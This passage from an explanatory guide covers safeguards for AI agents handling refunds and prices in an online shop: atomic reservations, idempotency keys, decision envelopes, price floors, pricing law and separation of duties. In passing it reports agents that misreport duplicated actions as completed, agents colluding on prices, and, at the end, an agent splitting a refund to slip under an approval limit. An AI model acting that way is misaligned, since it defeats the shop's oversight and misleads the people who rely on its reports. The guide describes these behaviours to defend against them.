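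Sometimes the system that should supply a fact is down or out of date. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) allows three results when a program checks whether an action took effect: true, false and unknown. Checks on refund facts need the same three results. An empty refund history supports a refund if it came from a working, current ledger. If the layer couldn't reach the ledger, the result is unknown and the layer should hold the request.

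### Records that only certain programs may change

In April 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented a paper arguing that computer security research had served the military and neglected business. The military cared most about secrecy, while businesses cared more about integrity, which means that records are correct and change only in permitted ways. Somebody who can edit the headphone shop's refund ledger, for example, can collect the same refund again, whereas reading it only shows what customers sent back. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, which covers a meeting on the paper that October, lists the parts of Clark and Wilson's proposed policy as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail.

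A well-formed transaction is a change that users can make only through a program that keeps the records consistent. Clark and Wilson's example was double-entry bookkeeping, where every payment out has a matching entry in another account, so an error shows up when the books don't balance. In the headphone shop, agents and employees would issue refunds through a program that records the payment, raises the order's "refunded" field by the same amount and writes a log entry. They would not edit that field directly. Another program could check at any time that no order's refunds exceed what the customer paid.

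Clark and Wilson also required any program that accepts outside input to turn each possible value into a valid record or reject it. A customer's message and an agent's tool call are both outside input. For example, the program should match "order 4417" to a real order that belongs to this customer, or stop.

These programs keep the records consistent with one another, but they can't ensure that the records match what is in the warehouse. The ledger still balances if a returned box contains a brick instead of the product. To address this, Clark and Wilson relied on separation of duties, in which different people order goods, record their arrival and authorize payment, so that a false entry would take more than one dishonest person.

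### How one $120 order can cost $240

Accurate records also go out of date. A program may verify a fact, then act on it after it has changed, a problem security engineers call the gap between time of check and time of use. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) reviewed 66 simulated agent tasks in areas such as banking and travel and judged that 56 contained a possible gap of this kind. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, found only two papers on the problem, one of which was *Mind the Gap*.

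Suppose the headphones are back at the warehouse. The customer asks for the refund in the chat, and the warehouse's returns program also requests it. The customer's card has expired, so the shop pays by bank transfer. Both requests are over the $100 limit, so they need an employee's approval.

| Time | What happens | "Refunded" on the order entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The layer checks the chat request, reads "refunded: $0" and holds it for approval | $0 |
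| 10:01 | The layer checks the warehouse request, reads "refunded: $0" and holds it too | $0 |
| 10:05 | An employee approves the chat request. The refund program pays $120 and writes $0 + $120 | $120 |
| 10:06 | Another employee approves the warehouse request. The program pays $120 and writes $0 + $120 | $120 |

Both requests passed, and the shop has paid out $240. The order entry shows only $120 because the program added each refund to the total it had read earlier. Checking the order later therefore won't reveal the loss.

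Payment companies usually refuse to refund a card more than it was charged, which would have stopped this if the card had still worked. That limit would not stop two $40 refunds for the same scratched case, because they total only $80. According to the *refund-guard* documentation, payment companies block technically invalid refunds but don't know the shop's rules.

Reading the order again just before paying would have caught the duplicate at 10:06, but it wouldn't help if both employees clicked at the same moment. Lilienthal and Hong cut the average gap between the check and the action from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 by merging them into a single tool, but two requests can still both read the old total within that gap.

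An atomic reservation closes the gap. An operation is atomic if no other operation can come between its parts. Here the database checks the balance and sets the money aside in one instruction:

```
UPDATE orders
SET reserved = reserved + 120
WHERE id = 4417
  AND paid - refunded - reserved >= 120;
```

The database makes changes to an order one at a time. For the chat request, 120 − 0 − 0 = 120, so the condition holds and the database reserves $120. For the warehouse request, 120 − 0 − 120 = 0, so the condition fails, nothing changes and the layer denies the refund. After a successful payment, the refund program moves the $120 from "reserved" to "refunded". If the payment definitely failed, the program releases the reserved $120.

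The shop should reserve the money when the first request goes on hold, so that no employee spends time on the duplicate. It then needs to release the money if nobody approves the refund within, say, two days.

*refund-guard* takes the refunded total from the shop's server when the server sets up the refund tool and doesn't reserve anything, so two tools set up at the same moment would both start from $0. According to its documentation, the shop is responsible for keeping the data fresh.

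### When the payment company doesn't answer

Even with a valid reservation, the refund program could issue the same refund twice. If it sends a request for $120 and gets no reply, the payment company may or may not have paid, so sending the request again could produce a second payment.

An idempotency key is an identifier attached to a request so that repeating the request doesn't carry it out twice. If a program sends a refund request twice with the same key, the payment company pays once and returns its original response the second time.

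When an agent gets no reply to a payment request, it can't always prevent a double payment by looking for the payment before it tries again, as Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*. The network may have lost the request or may just be slow to deliver it, and the agent may find no payment in either case. If it resends the request in case the first was lost, it will also resend when the first is only slow, and both requests will eventually arrive. Waiting helps only if somebody knows the longest possible delay.

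Li also measured the effect over 25,930 runs with simulated services. When the records could show what had happened, the strongest models, told to act exactly once, duplicated an action in 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still on its way, they did so in 56%. Letting agents attach a key to every action cut the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it when they retried. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, so a shop can't count on its agent to notice. The simulated refund tool ignored repeats by design, so the duplicates were of other actions, such as charges and emails.

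The shop's software should therefore create the key. Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time period. In a small simulation with one Google model, combining such keys with a check before each retry reduced duplicates. But a retry just after the period changes would get a new key, and so would a second agent refunding the same order. The security vendor Arcjet's guide *How do I prevent an AI agent from taking irreversible actions?* ties the key to the stored approval instead, so a double click or a restarted program repeats the same key. It also takes the amount from that approval, which prevents an agent from turning an approved $40 into $400. In the example above, though, two employees gave two approvals, which would have produced two keys, so the shop also needs the reservation.

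### The decision envelope

The duplicate refund depended on one number, but a sale can depend on the price, the stock, a promotion and the buyer's spending limit. Any of these may change before the order goes through. *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (Sfiris, 2026) proposes a general way to catch such changes.

In this design, the shop puts each decision in an envelope, a structured record of the answer to one requested action. The envelope identifies the actor, the action, the order or product, and the channel the answer is meant for, such as a checkout page or a support tool. It also lists the records the answer is based on, the reasons for the answer and its expiry time.

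The envelope contains three hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different hash. The input hash covers the request and the records the shop relied on. The result hash covers the answer. The shop signs the decision hash, which covers the other two hashes and the versions of the format and rules. Separate hashes let the shop tell a change in the facts from a change in the answer. Just before the action runs, the shop compares the records behind the envelope with the current ones. If they differ, it rejects the old decision and makes a new one.

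Sfiris separates eligibility, which is whether the shop can validly make the deal, from authority, which is whether the actor may request it. Suppose a buyer's agent has a valid mandate for headphones that have sold out. The envelope records the lack of stock as the reason for the block and marks the payment authority "not evaluated", and the shop never contacts the payment company. If the headphones are in stock but the mandate has expired, the envelope records the expired mandate as the reason. This distinction helps because the buyer can fix an expired mandate but can't restock the shop.

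Sfiris ran eight scenarios on a small open-source version. Seven started with a valid action, and then one fact changed:

- the price changed before checkout finished
- a promotion stopped applying
- the stock ran out
- the total rose above the buyer's spending limit
- the evidence behind an AI-written product claim disappeared
- a delivery promise went out of date
- the return policy no longer allowed the return

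The software allowed all seven actions at first and stopped all seven after the change. It blocked six and requested fresh information for the seventh, the delivery promise. The eighth scenario started with a blocked decision stored in a program object that was built to return "allowed" when read a second time. The software read the object once, worked from its own copy and kept the block.

In five further tests, known as ablations, Sfiris switched off one safeguard at a time.

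| Safeguard switched off | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Comparing records just before the action | An earlier checkout decision stayed valid after the price changed |
| Working from a single fixed copy | The rigged object turned a blocked decision into an allowed one |
| Tying the decision to one channel | The software accepted a decision meant for a product feed in a tool |
| Matching the decision to the live request | The software accepted it for a different action, actor or subject |
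| Passing refusals on to derived text | Text based on a refused claim became usable |

With the safeguards on, the software contained all five failures.

The ablations are the more informative half, because they show that each safeguard affects the outcome in at least one case. Sfiris wrote the design, the seven rules, the scenarios, the expected answers and the deliberately broken versions, and acknowledges the risk of bias. A perfect score on tests like these does not measure how often the design would fail in practice. The tests did not include contradictory promotions or a stock count that was wrong from the start. A hash would not catch a price that was already wrong when it was hashed.

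The tests also don't show how often the design would delay valid sales. If a shop hashed its whole stock entry, a drop from 40 pairs of headphones to 39 would change the hash and force a new decision for every open checkout. Sfiris didn't test simultaneous requests either. If two refund requests were checked against their records at the same instant, "refunded: $0" would be unchanged for both, so the comparison needs an atomic reservation behind it. An independent test on real orders from a busy shop would be much more informative.

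### Photos of damaged goods

No database records whether a bedsheet arrived torn. Many sellers accept a photo instead of requiring a return because, as Practical Ecommerce explains, handling and inspecting returned goods can cost more than they are worth. Accepting a photo saves that money only if the photo is real.

Whether it is cheaper to trust photos or require returns depends on how many damage claims are fake. Let *r* be the refund, *c* the cost of a return and *f* the share of claims that are fake. If requiring a return stops every fake claim and the returned goods are worthless, trusting photos loses *f* × *r* per claim on average, while requiring returns costs (1 − *f*) × *c*. Photos are therefore cheaper as long as *f* < *c* / (*r* + *c*). If a return costs $12, the limit is about 17% for a $60 speaker and 9% for the $120 headphones. Image generators increase *f* because faking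 a photo of a crack no longer takes any skill.

It is hard to say how much refund fraud using AI-generated images has increased. The OECD's incident monitor, which summarizes news reports with AI, has a July 2025 entry, *AI-Generated Fake Images Used for E-Commerce Refund Fraud in China* (2025), on fake images and videos used to get refunds without a return. By March 2026 the monitor had a similar entry for Vinted, Amazon and the French retailer Fnac, *AI-Generated Images Enable Sophisticated Refund Fraud on Vinted and E-Commerce Platforms* (2026). That month, Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge* (2026) reported that a shopper had sent photos of torn sheets to the chief executive's team at the bedding brand Boll & Branch. The tear didn't look like frayed cotton, and one photo still had an AI watermark. A search of recent tickets found a handful of similar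 cases.

Much of the data on scale comes from Forter, a company that sells fraud detection. Retail Gazette's *Retailers face surge in AI-generated fake damage claims and refund scams* (2026) reports Forter's finding that AI-made damage claims are the fastest-growing form of return abuse. According to Home of Direct Commerce's *80 per cent of retail fraud uses AI and returns abuse rising*, Forter saw returns abuse rise 15% in six months and stopped an $800,000 ring that bought cheap items, generated "broken" images of them and kept both the goods and the refunds. Neither report gives the share of claims that are fake, which a shop would need for the calculation above.

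People in the trade disagree about whether a model should judge these photos. One argument for using a model is that people are no longer good at judging them. Zhang and colleagues cite an average accuracy of 61% for people trying to spot AI-made images. Their interviewees also said they had too many tickets to examine each one, and several merchants wanted a detection tool in the chat window.

However, the tools they have are weak. One merchant's tool looked mainly for watermarks, and a platform worker said the platform's chatbot could mistake an AI-made image for evidence of a real quality problem. *TGIF2* (2026), a set of AI-edited images for testing detectors, shows that synthetic-image detectors can flag a picture that a model has regenerated in full but aren't designed to locate the edited part. A fake crack added to a genuine photo may cover only a very small area of it.

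Models also have trouble with genuine photos. *PhoneQC* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had models fill in the inspection form for 335 second-hand phones from the sellers' pictures. One small open model scored 26.6 out of 100, and 33.3 after extra training. I wouldn't read much into the exact scores, because the models saw at most three shrunken images per phone, while sellers upload up to six views and a diagnostic screen, and none of the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

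*MindFlow* (2025), a design for support agents, offers a compromise in which a vision model describes the damage but doesn't make the decision. This makes mistakes easier to trace, but the model can still accurately describe a fake crack, so the admission layer should treat the description as part of the customer's claim.

Forter argues that nobody can reliably spot the fakes by eye any more, and that sellers should also weigh the customer's history of returns and refunds. That history comes from source records, but it describes the customer rather than the sheets, and an honest first-time buyer has none. A merchant in the study by Zhang and colleagues also objected to platforms using credit data to judge the quality of returned goods.

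Some merchants ask for more angles or a video, which one platform worker said fraudsters usually can't produce. I doubt this will keep working, because the OECD's 2025 entry already mentions fake videos. Offering an exchange or a return seems likely to work for longer, since one merchant said that people with fake claims refuse these offers because they want the money.

The headphone shop could accept a photo as enough evidence for small claims, up to a limit based on its own losses, and ask for the goods back above that limit. A photo can't show that an earcup is silent, so for that claim the shop has little choice but to ask for the headphones back. A warehouse inspector can then plug them in, listen and record the result, which gives the admission layer a source record to check.

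## Whether the price is allowed

The admission layer has to test the price itself, because an agent with authority over prices, working from accurate records, can still propose one that loses money or breaks the law. A wrong price applies to every order until somebody notices, whereas a wrong refund costs the shop one payment.

Most of the tests are arithmetic. In the table, the headphones again cost the shop $70 and sell for $120. The floor follows from the shop's 20% margin, and the other limits are examples of what a shop might choose.

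| Rule | Limit for the headphones | A change that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | $87.50 | A cut to $85 |
| Ceiling | $150 | A rise to $1,200 after a decimal point slips |
| Largest single change | 10% a day | A cut from $120 to $100 |
| Cumulative change | 25% from the last price a person approved | A cut from $97.20 to $89 |
| Discount stacking | Price after all discounts at or above the floor | 15% off and 20% off together |
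| Scope | This product, US site, all customers | The same cut on every product |
| Start and end | 1 to 7 December, New York time | A discount with no end date |
| Products changed at once | 50 | One request that reprices 4,000 products |

### Floors, steps and stacked discounts

The layer should calculate the floor from the current cost record each time, because a stored floor goes out of date. If the supplier raises the cost to $80, the floor becomes $100, and a sale price of $96 is too low even though nobody has changed it. The calculation should also include fees. If the cost is $70 and the shop sells through a marketplace that keeps 15% of the price, the floor is $70 / (1 − 0.20 − 0.15), or $107.69. At $96, the marketplace would take $14.40 and leave the shop $11.60, a margin of about 12%.

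A limit on the size of a single change catches mistakes that leave the price between the floor and the ceiling, such as typing $100 for $110. It doesn't stop a series of smaller cuts. Three daily cuts of 10% take the headphones from $120 to $108, then $97.20, then $87.48. Each cut is within the limit, but the last one puts the price two cents below the floor. With no floor, about 90 such cuts would bring the price down to a penny, which would take an hour and a half for a program that could make one cut a minute.

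The cumulative limit stops the slide a little earlier, at $90. It works only if the layer measures from a fixed point, such as the last price a person approved, because measuring from yesterday's price would limit only the size of each step.

If the layer checks discounts one at a time, it can allow a combined price that is too low. A 15% promotion brings the headphones to $102 and a 20% promotion brings them to $96, so each passes. A customer who can use both pays $120 × 0.85 × 0.80 = $81.60, and the shop's margin falls to 14%. An agent that creates the second promotion may lack information about the first.

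The sequence in which discounts are applied can also decide the result. Suppose a customer has 15% off and a $15 coupon. If the checkout takes the percentage first, the price is $102 − $15 = $87, which fails by 50 cents. If it takes the coupon first, the price is $105 × 0.85 = $89.25, which passes. So the layer should get the final price from the checkout program rather than calculate it separately. It makes sense to run this test twice, first on the worst combination when the agent proposes a promotion, and again on the customer's actual order. A shop that tests only the order will have to disappoint customers who have already seen the offer.

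Some shop software has a setting to limit the stacking of discounts. Magento's *Price Rule Examples*, from an older version of its documentation, lists three rules in order of priority: 10% off, $2 off and 5% off. The $2 rule has "discard subsequent rules" switched on, so the headphones would go from $120 to $108 to $106, and the 5% discount would not apply. But each rule has its own setting. If an agent adds a new promotion at the top of the list with the setting off, it will stack with the others, so the shop still needs a minimum final price.

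A correct discount can also reach the wrong people. A 25% student discount gives a price of $90, which the shop can afford. If the agent leaves the customer group blank and the software treats a blank as "everyone", every customer gets the $90 price. The layer should deny a price change with a missing field and never fill in a default.

Failing closed is the safe choice for refunds, but if the layer is down when a sale should end, it blocks the price change and leaves the sale price in effect. The shop can avoid this by having the layer approve the start and end of the sale as one action, including the price that follows.

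### Repricing tools and the penny sale of 2014

Sellers were automating prices long before they had AI agents. A repricing tool changes a seller's prices by fixed rules, usually to keep up with rivals. Amazon's *Manage automated pricing rules with SP-API* says developers must set "price guardrails" on a product to attach a pricing rule to it safely, and that each product can have only one rule at a time. In Amazon's own repricing tool, sellers must set a minimum price, but the maximum is optional, according to *Automate pricing*. If a seller sets no maximum, Amazon keeps the offer from rising significantly above recent prices, according to *What is Automate Pricing?* A seller who wants a particular maximum has to enter it. Adobe's *Intelligent Repricing Rule*, archived documentation for an older version of its shop software, describes a similar minimum for automated prices on Amazon.

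A minimum price is only as reliable as the number used to calculate it. Shoppingfeed's *How to set a minimum / maximum price on your products*, a help page from a company that sends shops' listings to marketplaces, suggests using the purchase price if the seller has recorded it. Otherwise, the seller can multiply the current price by 0.6 for the minimum and 1.5 for the maximum. For the headphones, that gives a minimum of $72, at which the shop would earn $2 a pair, and a maximum of $180. If the price fell to $72 and someone repeated the calculation, the new minimum would be $43.20, far below cost.

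On 12 December 2014, software repriced many British sellers' products without an effective price floor. Between 7 and 8 in the evening, the repricing tool RepricerExpress cut prices on Amazon's UK site to as little as 1p, according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014). Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) describes a self-reinforcing loop in which the software kept lowering prices, and puts some sellers' losses at up to $30,000.

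Amazon cancelled the "vast majority" of the purchases, according to Engadget's *Amazon UK glitch sells thousands of products for a penny* (2014), but too late for some sellers. The owner of Go2Games, a video game retailer, told Channel 4 News that the company had already shipped goods worth £10,990.78. RepricerExpress took several more hours to restore the original prices where it could (Bold, 2014). A seller also cannot assume that a court will let it undo sales at absurd prices, as the Singapore case Quoine v B2C2 showed.

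A step limit alone would only have slowed the fall in prices. A floor based on cost would have stopped it, as long as a separate program enforced the floor, because a fault in a repricing tool can also affect the limits stored inside it. A limit on the number of products changed at once would also have helped, by holding changes after the first 50 for a person to review. The incident shows how much stock a seller can lose in one hour on a Friday evening, but not how often AI agents misprice, because the tool was not an AI agent.

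### Emergencies and sale prices

Some laws set limits that the layer can calculate if it has the date, the place and the shop's past prices. Many US states restrict price rises during emergencies. Section 396 of California's Penal Code generally caps the price of listed essentials, which include batteries but not headphones, at 10% above the price just before an official declaration. If the shop sold a pack of batteries for $10 before a wildfire emergency, it may charge at most $11 afterwards. A pricing agent will tend to raise the price when demand for batteries jumps during the emergency, and an ordinary ceiling of $15 won't keep it within the legal cap. The layer needs a current list of declared emergencies and the regions they cover.

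The legal cap can also be lower than the shop's own floor. Suppose the supplier raises the cost of the batteries from $7 to $9 during the emergency. With a 20% margin, the floor is now $11.25, above the $11 cap, so no price passes both tests. California lets a seller exceed the cap if it can prove that higher supplier costs caused the increase. A person should decide whether the proof is good enough, so the layer should hold the change.

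Since May 2022, shops in the EU that announce a price reduction have had to show the prior price, normally the lowest price they charged in at least the 30 days before the reduction. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the German supermarket chain Aldi Süd, holding that shops must also calculate any advertised percentage discount from that price. EU countries can set different rules for perishable goods, products new to the market and sales with progressively deeper cuts.

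This rule is awkward for an agent that changes prices often. Suppose the headphones usually cost 120 euros, but two weeks ago the agent cut them to 102 for a day. If the shop now wants to sell them at 96, it can't advertise 20% off. The prior price is 102, so the reduction is 6 euros, or about 6%. If the agent's one-day price had been 90, the shop couldn't advertise 96 as a reduction at all. A one-day cut can therefore limit the discounts the shop can advertise for a month. The layer can prevent false claims by calculating the prior price from the shop's price log, and it can warn the agent before such a cut.

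### Different prices for different customers

Floors and ceilings apply to one price at a time, so they can't detect when two customers pay different amounts for the same thing. That happened on Instacart, an American grocery delivery platform, which had bought the pricing software Eversight in 2022. Retailers could use the software to learn how much shoppers would pay by showing them different prices.

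In September 2025, Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups ran five experiments on the platform. They recruited 437 volunteers, who looked up the same products from the same store at the same time and took screenshots of the prices (Gardner and Gedye, *Same Cart Different Price*, 2026). About 74% of the items had at least two prices, and the gap on some products reached 23%, according to IBTimes UK's *New York Just Banned Shops From Charging You More* (2026). At one Safeway store in Seattle, a box of Wheat Thins had five different prices.

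The groups estimated that the price differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. Instacart told CBS News that this figure came from an "atypical" basket with the largest possible gap on every item (*Why AI could end the price tag as we know it*). The company also said that it didn't use personal data to set prices, that the differences were negligible and that the tests were random. In a reply reported by CBS (2025), it said that ten retail partners took part and that the tests were "not dynamic pricing" because prices never changed in real time. Instacart ended the program on 22 December 2025 (Fortune, *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay*, 2025). According to Quartz, it promised that two families shopping for the same items at the same store at the same time would see the same prices.

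The screenshots are good evidence that shoppers saw different prices, and Instacart acknowledged that they did. But they can't show why a shopper saw a particular price, and whether a price is legal often depends on the reason. The layer can enforce Instacart's later promise with a rule that checks that each product has one price per store at any moment, but proving that nobody used personal data is much harder.

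New York State Senate's *Section 349-A* (2025) requires a business that sets a price using an algorithm and a consumer's personal data to display "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" near the price. The law exempts insurers, many financial firms, and prices for existing subscribers that are below their contract price. The attorney general must first send the business a cease-and-desist letter. If the business continues, a court can impose a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation.

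A random price test that used no personal data would not need the notice. However, under the law, personal data includes anything that someone could reasonably link to a specific consumer or device. A shop that keeps each customer's price steady during a test has to record which account saw which price, and that record may count as personal data. The shop should ask a lawyer before assuming that a random test needs no notice.

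Retailers challenged the law as compelled speech. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed their case in October 2025 (Wang, *NY Wins Right to Enforce Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Rules*), and the notice became compulsory on 10 November. The dispute then moved to a federal appeals court, where the privacy group EPIC (2026) filed a brief supporting the law in February. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that opposes the law, lists the appeal as pending on its page *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025).

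Other legislators have gone further and banned some personalized prices, according to National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* and Smalley's *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (2026).

| Place | Status at the start of December 2026 | What the law covers |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | In force since 1 October 2026 | Higher personalized prices for untaxed food, at large food stores and delivery services |
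| New Jersey | Signed in 2026 | Prices set with data such as location, browsing history and income |
| Connecticut | Starts on 1 July 2027 | Most personalized prices at retailers and delivery services |
| Seattle | Signed in October 2026 | Personalized prices |
| New York City | Council passed it on 12 November 2026; starts a year after the mayor signs | Personalized prices, with exceptions for some discounts |
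| New York State | Legislature passed it in June 2026; governor has not signed | Personalized prices, with exceptions for some discounts |

The exceptions matter as much as the bans, because a sales agent mostly gives discounts. WXXI News' *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive* (2026) reports that, as the state attorney general's office reads the New York State bill, a shop could offer "just for you" coupons on things a family often buys, but not a discount to persuade a customer to buy something already in the cart. An agent with a sales target and a discount tool could easily make the second kind of offer in a chat, and the price might still be well above the floor. The bill would allow a fine of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one.

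Grocers say the wording is so unclear that they may stop offering loyalty programs. Supporters reply that the bill protects programs that customers choose to join. For a shop with agents, the practical difficulty is that the layer needs data on the kind of discount as well as its size.

New York City's version is easier for software to apply. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026), a shop may base a discount on a customer's purchases from that shop, but may not combine them with other personal data such as browsing behavior. The layer can check which databases the discount program read. Customers will also be able to ask what personal data the business considered in setting a price, and how. To answer accurately, the shop needs a log of the data used, because an agent's language model can write a plausible explanation that had nothing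 to do with how the price was set.

### Software shared with competitors

A shop that matches the price on a rival's website is competing in the ordinary way. The position is less clear when both shops use the same pricing software. California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates the "common pricing algorithm", which means any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price. *Business and Professions Code section 16729*, as published by Public.Law, prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement that illegally restrains trade, or while coercing someone else to adopt the prices it recommends.

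The definition covers a lot of ordinary software. "Competitor data" includes public prices, according to A&O Shearman's *California Trains Its Sights On Algorithmic Collusion* (2026), so a repricing tool that many sellers use to follow each other's listings probably meets the definition. Using one is still legal unless there is an agreement or coercion. The law doesn't cover a company's own tool that no one else uses, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* (2026). Nobody yet knows how courts will treat two rival shops whose separate agents run on the same company's language model.

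Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing Risk* argues that the law makes it much easier to start a case, because a complaint need only make an agreement plausible, without ruling out independent decisions. A&O Shearman replies that most California courts already worked this way. A companion law also raised the maximum criminal fine for a company from $1 million to $6 million per violation and added a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

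A lawsuit from June 2026 may settle some of this. Drivers accuse the owners of more than 1,700 California gas stations, including Walmart and Marathon Petroleum, of using the pricing software Kalibrate to avoid competing. Popular Information's *Gas stations are using AI to inflate prices, new lawsuit alleges* summarizes the complaint, which claims that stations using the software charge 6 to 30 cents more per gallon. It also describes a feature that lets a station start or join a "restoration", in which nearly all the stations in an area raise prices together. These are allegations, and any higher prices at those stations could have other causes, such as better locations.

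It is also unsettled whether these laws are constitutional. On 29 September 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked part of a New York law against rent-setting software, ruling that the software's recommendations are commercial speech. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, 2026) reports that the judge called it a "close call". The same reasoning could weaken the bans on personalized prices. A shop should therefore keep each legal limit as a separate rule with its own region and dates, so that someone can switch one off without affecting the others.

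### How the agent reached the price

Suppose the pricing agent proposes $118 for the headphones, which is above the floor, below the ceiling and less than 2% from the old price. The agent may have matched a price on a rival's public website, taken the number from a tool that pools several sellers' private sales figures, or worked out from a customer's messages that the customer was in a hurry. The tool call is identical in all three cases, so no check on the price alone can tell them apart.

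The layer needs a record of what went into the price: the tools that recommended it, the source of any competitor data, and any personal data. Sfiris's decision envelope has room for this record. The programs that supplied the data should write it, because the agent might leave something out. The layer can then apply ordinary rules to the record. For example, it can deny a price based on a rival's private data, and hold a New York customer's price that was based on personal data until the notice is in place.

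Keeping the data away from the agent is safer still. A pricing agent that can't open customer profiles or read support chats can't base a price on them. Some discrimination is still possible, because harmless-looking data can stand in for sensitive data. For example, a good deal about a customer's income and ethnic background can be inferred from a delivery postcode. Maryland's law covers information that identifies a protected characteristic "directly or by implication". To find such effects, a shop has to compare what customers in different neighborhoods paid over some weeks. A gap may have an innocent cause, such as delivery costs, so it should lead to an investigation rather than an automatic denial.

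Collusion is harder to detect from inside one shop. Agents in simulated markets have fixed prices by messaging each other, and a layer can at least block or hold messages to competitors about prices. But two agents might also learn to follow each other's increases without communicating, and each shop's layer would then have only a series of small, permitted increases to check. The shop could hold any increase that closely follows a rival's and have a person ask why the agent proposed it, though the reason will often be that costs rose for everyone.

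## When someone else must approve

The shop still wants a person to review some actions before they run, even when they pass every rule on authority, facts and price. Each review takes an employee's time and keeps a customer waiting, so the shop has to choose which actions are worth reviewing. It also has to decide who may approve them and what an approval permits.

### When a review pays for itself

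Let *p* be the chance that a proposed refund is wrong, *d* the share of wrong refunds that a reviewer catches, *L* the shop's loss on a wrong refund and *c* the cost of a review. On average, a review saves *p* × *d* × *L*, so it saves more than it costs when *L* is above the break-even loss of *c* / (*p* × *d*).

Suppose 5% of refunds are wrong, reviewers catch 80% of those, and a review costs $4, which is eight minutes at $30 an hour. Reviews then break even at a refund of $4 / (0.05 × 0.8) = $100, the same as the headphone shop's limit. If tired reviewers catch only 40%, the break-even refund rises to $200. Reviewing a $150 refund would then save $3 on average and cost $4. These numbers are illustrative, and a shop would have to measure its own.

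The formula leaves out the good refunds that reviewers refuse. If they refuse 10% of them and each refusal costs $10 in extra messages and lost goodwill, a review costs another 0.95 × 0.10 × $10 = $0.95, and the break-even rises from $100 to about $124. The formula also treats *p* and *d* as fixed. Fraudsters who discover a $100 limit will ask for $99, which raises *p* for requests just below the limit. Lowering the limit gives the same employees more requests to review, which may lower *d*. Because the formula uses averages, it also doesn't show the risk of a rare loss large enough to close a small shop.

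### Which actions to hold, and who decides

| Reason to hold | Example at the headphone shop | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Large amount | A $120 refund | An employee whose own limit covers it |
| Hard to reverse | A refund by bank transfer instead of to the card | A finance employee |
| New to the shop | The first payment to a supplier's new bank account | A finance employee, after calling the supplier's old number |
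| Exception to policy | A return after 40 days, when the shop allows 30 | Someone who may waive the returns policy |
| Access grant | A new email address on Ben's account | Ben, through the address already on file |

Irreversibility matters because it raises *L*. Arcjet counts an action as irreversible if undoing it depends on another organization, a backup that may not exist, or a person who has already seen the message. The shop can cancel $120 of store credit until the customer spends it, but it needs a bank's help to recover a $120 transfer. If the shop recovers three quarters of the credit it issues by mistake, *L* is $30 and a review costs more than it saves.

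*p* is higher for unfamiliar actions. If 20% of payments to new bank accounts are wrong, the break-even falls to $25. The formula is less useful for access grants, because someone who takes over Ben's account can do far more than collect one refund, so the shop should hold every access grant for approval.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which deny rules block dangerous actions, allow rules pass low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. The rest includes any request nobody anticipated, so the approval queue can grow quickly. For actions involving money, a shop can keep the queue shorter by denying anything no rule mentions and holding only the kinds of action it has listed for approval.

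### Separation of duties

Accountants settled who should approve payments long before AI agents existed. The current standard for US federal agencies is *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) from GAO, Congress's audit office. Under it, managers assign different people to authorize a transaction, process and record it, review it, and handle the assets involved. In the headphone shop, the agent proposes a refund, an employee authorizes it, and the refund program pays and records it. Somebody else should compare the refund ledger with the bank statement. FDIC's *Internal Routine and Controls*, a chapter from a 2004 manual for US bank examiners, similarly advises against letting people who can sign checks reconcile the bank's accounts at other banks.

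People often confuse dual control with separation of duties, according to BankersOnline, a site for bank staff. Separation of duties gives different steps to different people, while dual control requires two people for the same step, as when one employee has the key to a vault and another knows the combination. Banks also use a simpler arrangement for payments. *Why Dual Approval Matters* (Kayhan, 2024) describes it as a "maker" who creates the request and a "checker" who approves it. For a $120 refund, the agent can be the maker and one employee the checker. The shop could require two employees to approve a change to the refund limit.

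Agents give employees a new way around these rules. An employee can tell the agent to refund a friend's order and then approve the refund. The log lists the agent as proposer and the employee as approver, although the employee did both. The layer should record who prompted each proposal and bar that person from approving it. A second agent is a poor substitute for a human approver, since one message can mislead both agents, and in one agent-run business the AI manager approved most requests for leniency.

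GAO acknowledges that separation of duties cannot rule out fraud by two employees who work together. Where a team is too small to separate duties, GAO tells managers to design other controls. In such cases, NCUA's *Wire Transfer Internal Controls*, a guide for examiners of US credit unions, allows a board member to approve wire transfers. An owner who works alone could hold large payouts overnight and check the payment company's own list of them each morning.

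### Two refunds of $60

An agent can get around a $100 approval limit by splitting a $120 refund into two of $60. It may do this without being malicious or under attack, because it has found that smaller refunds go through.

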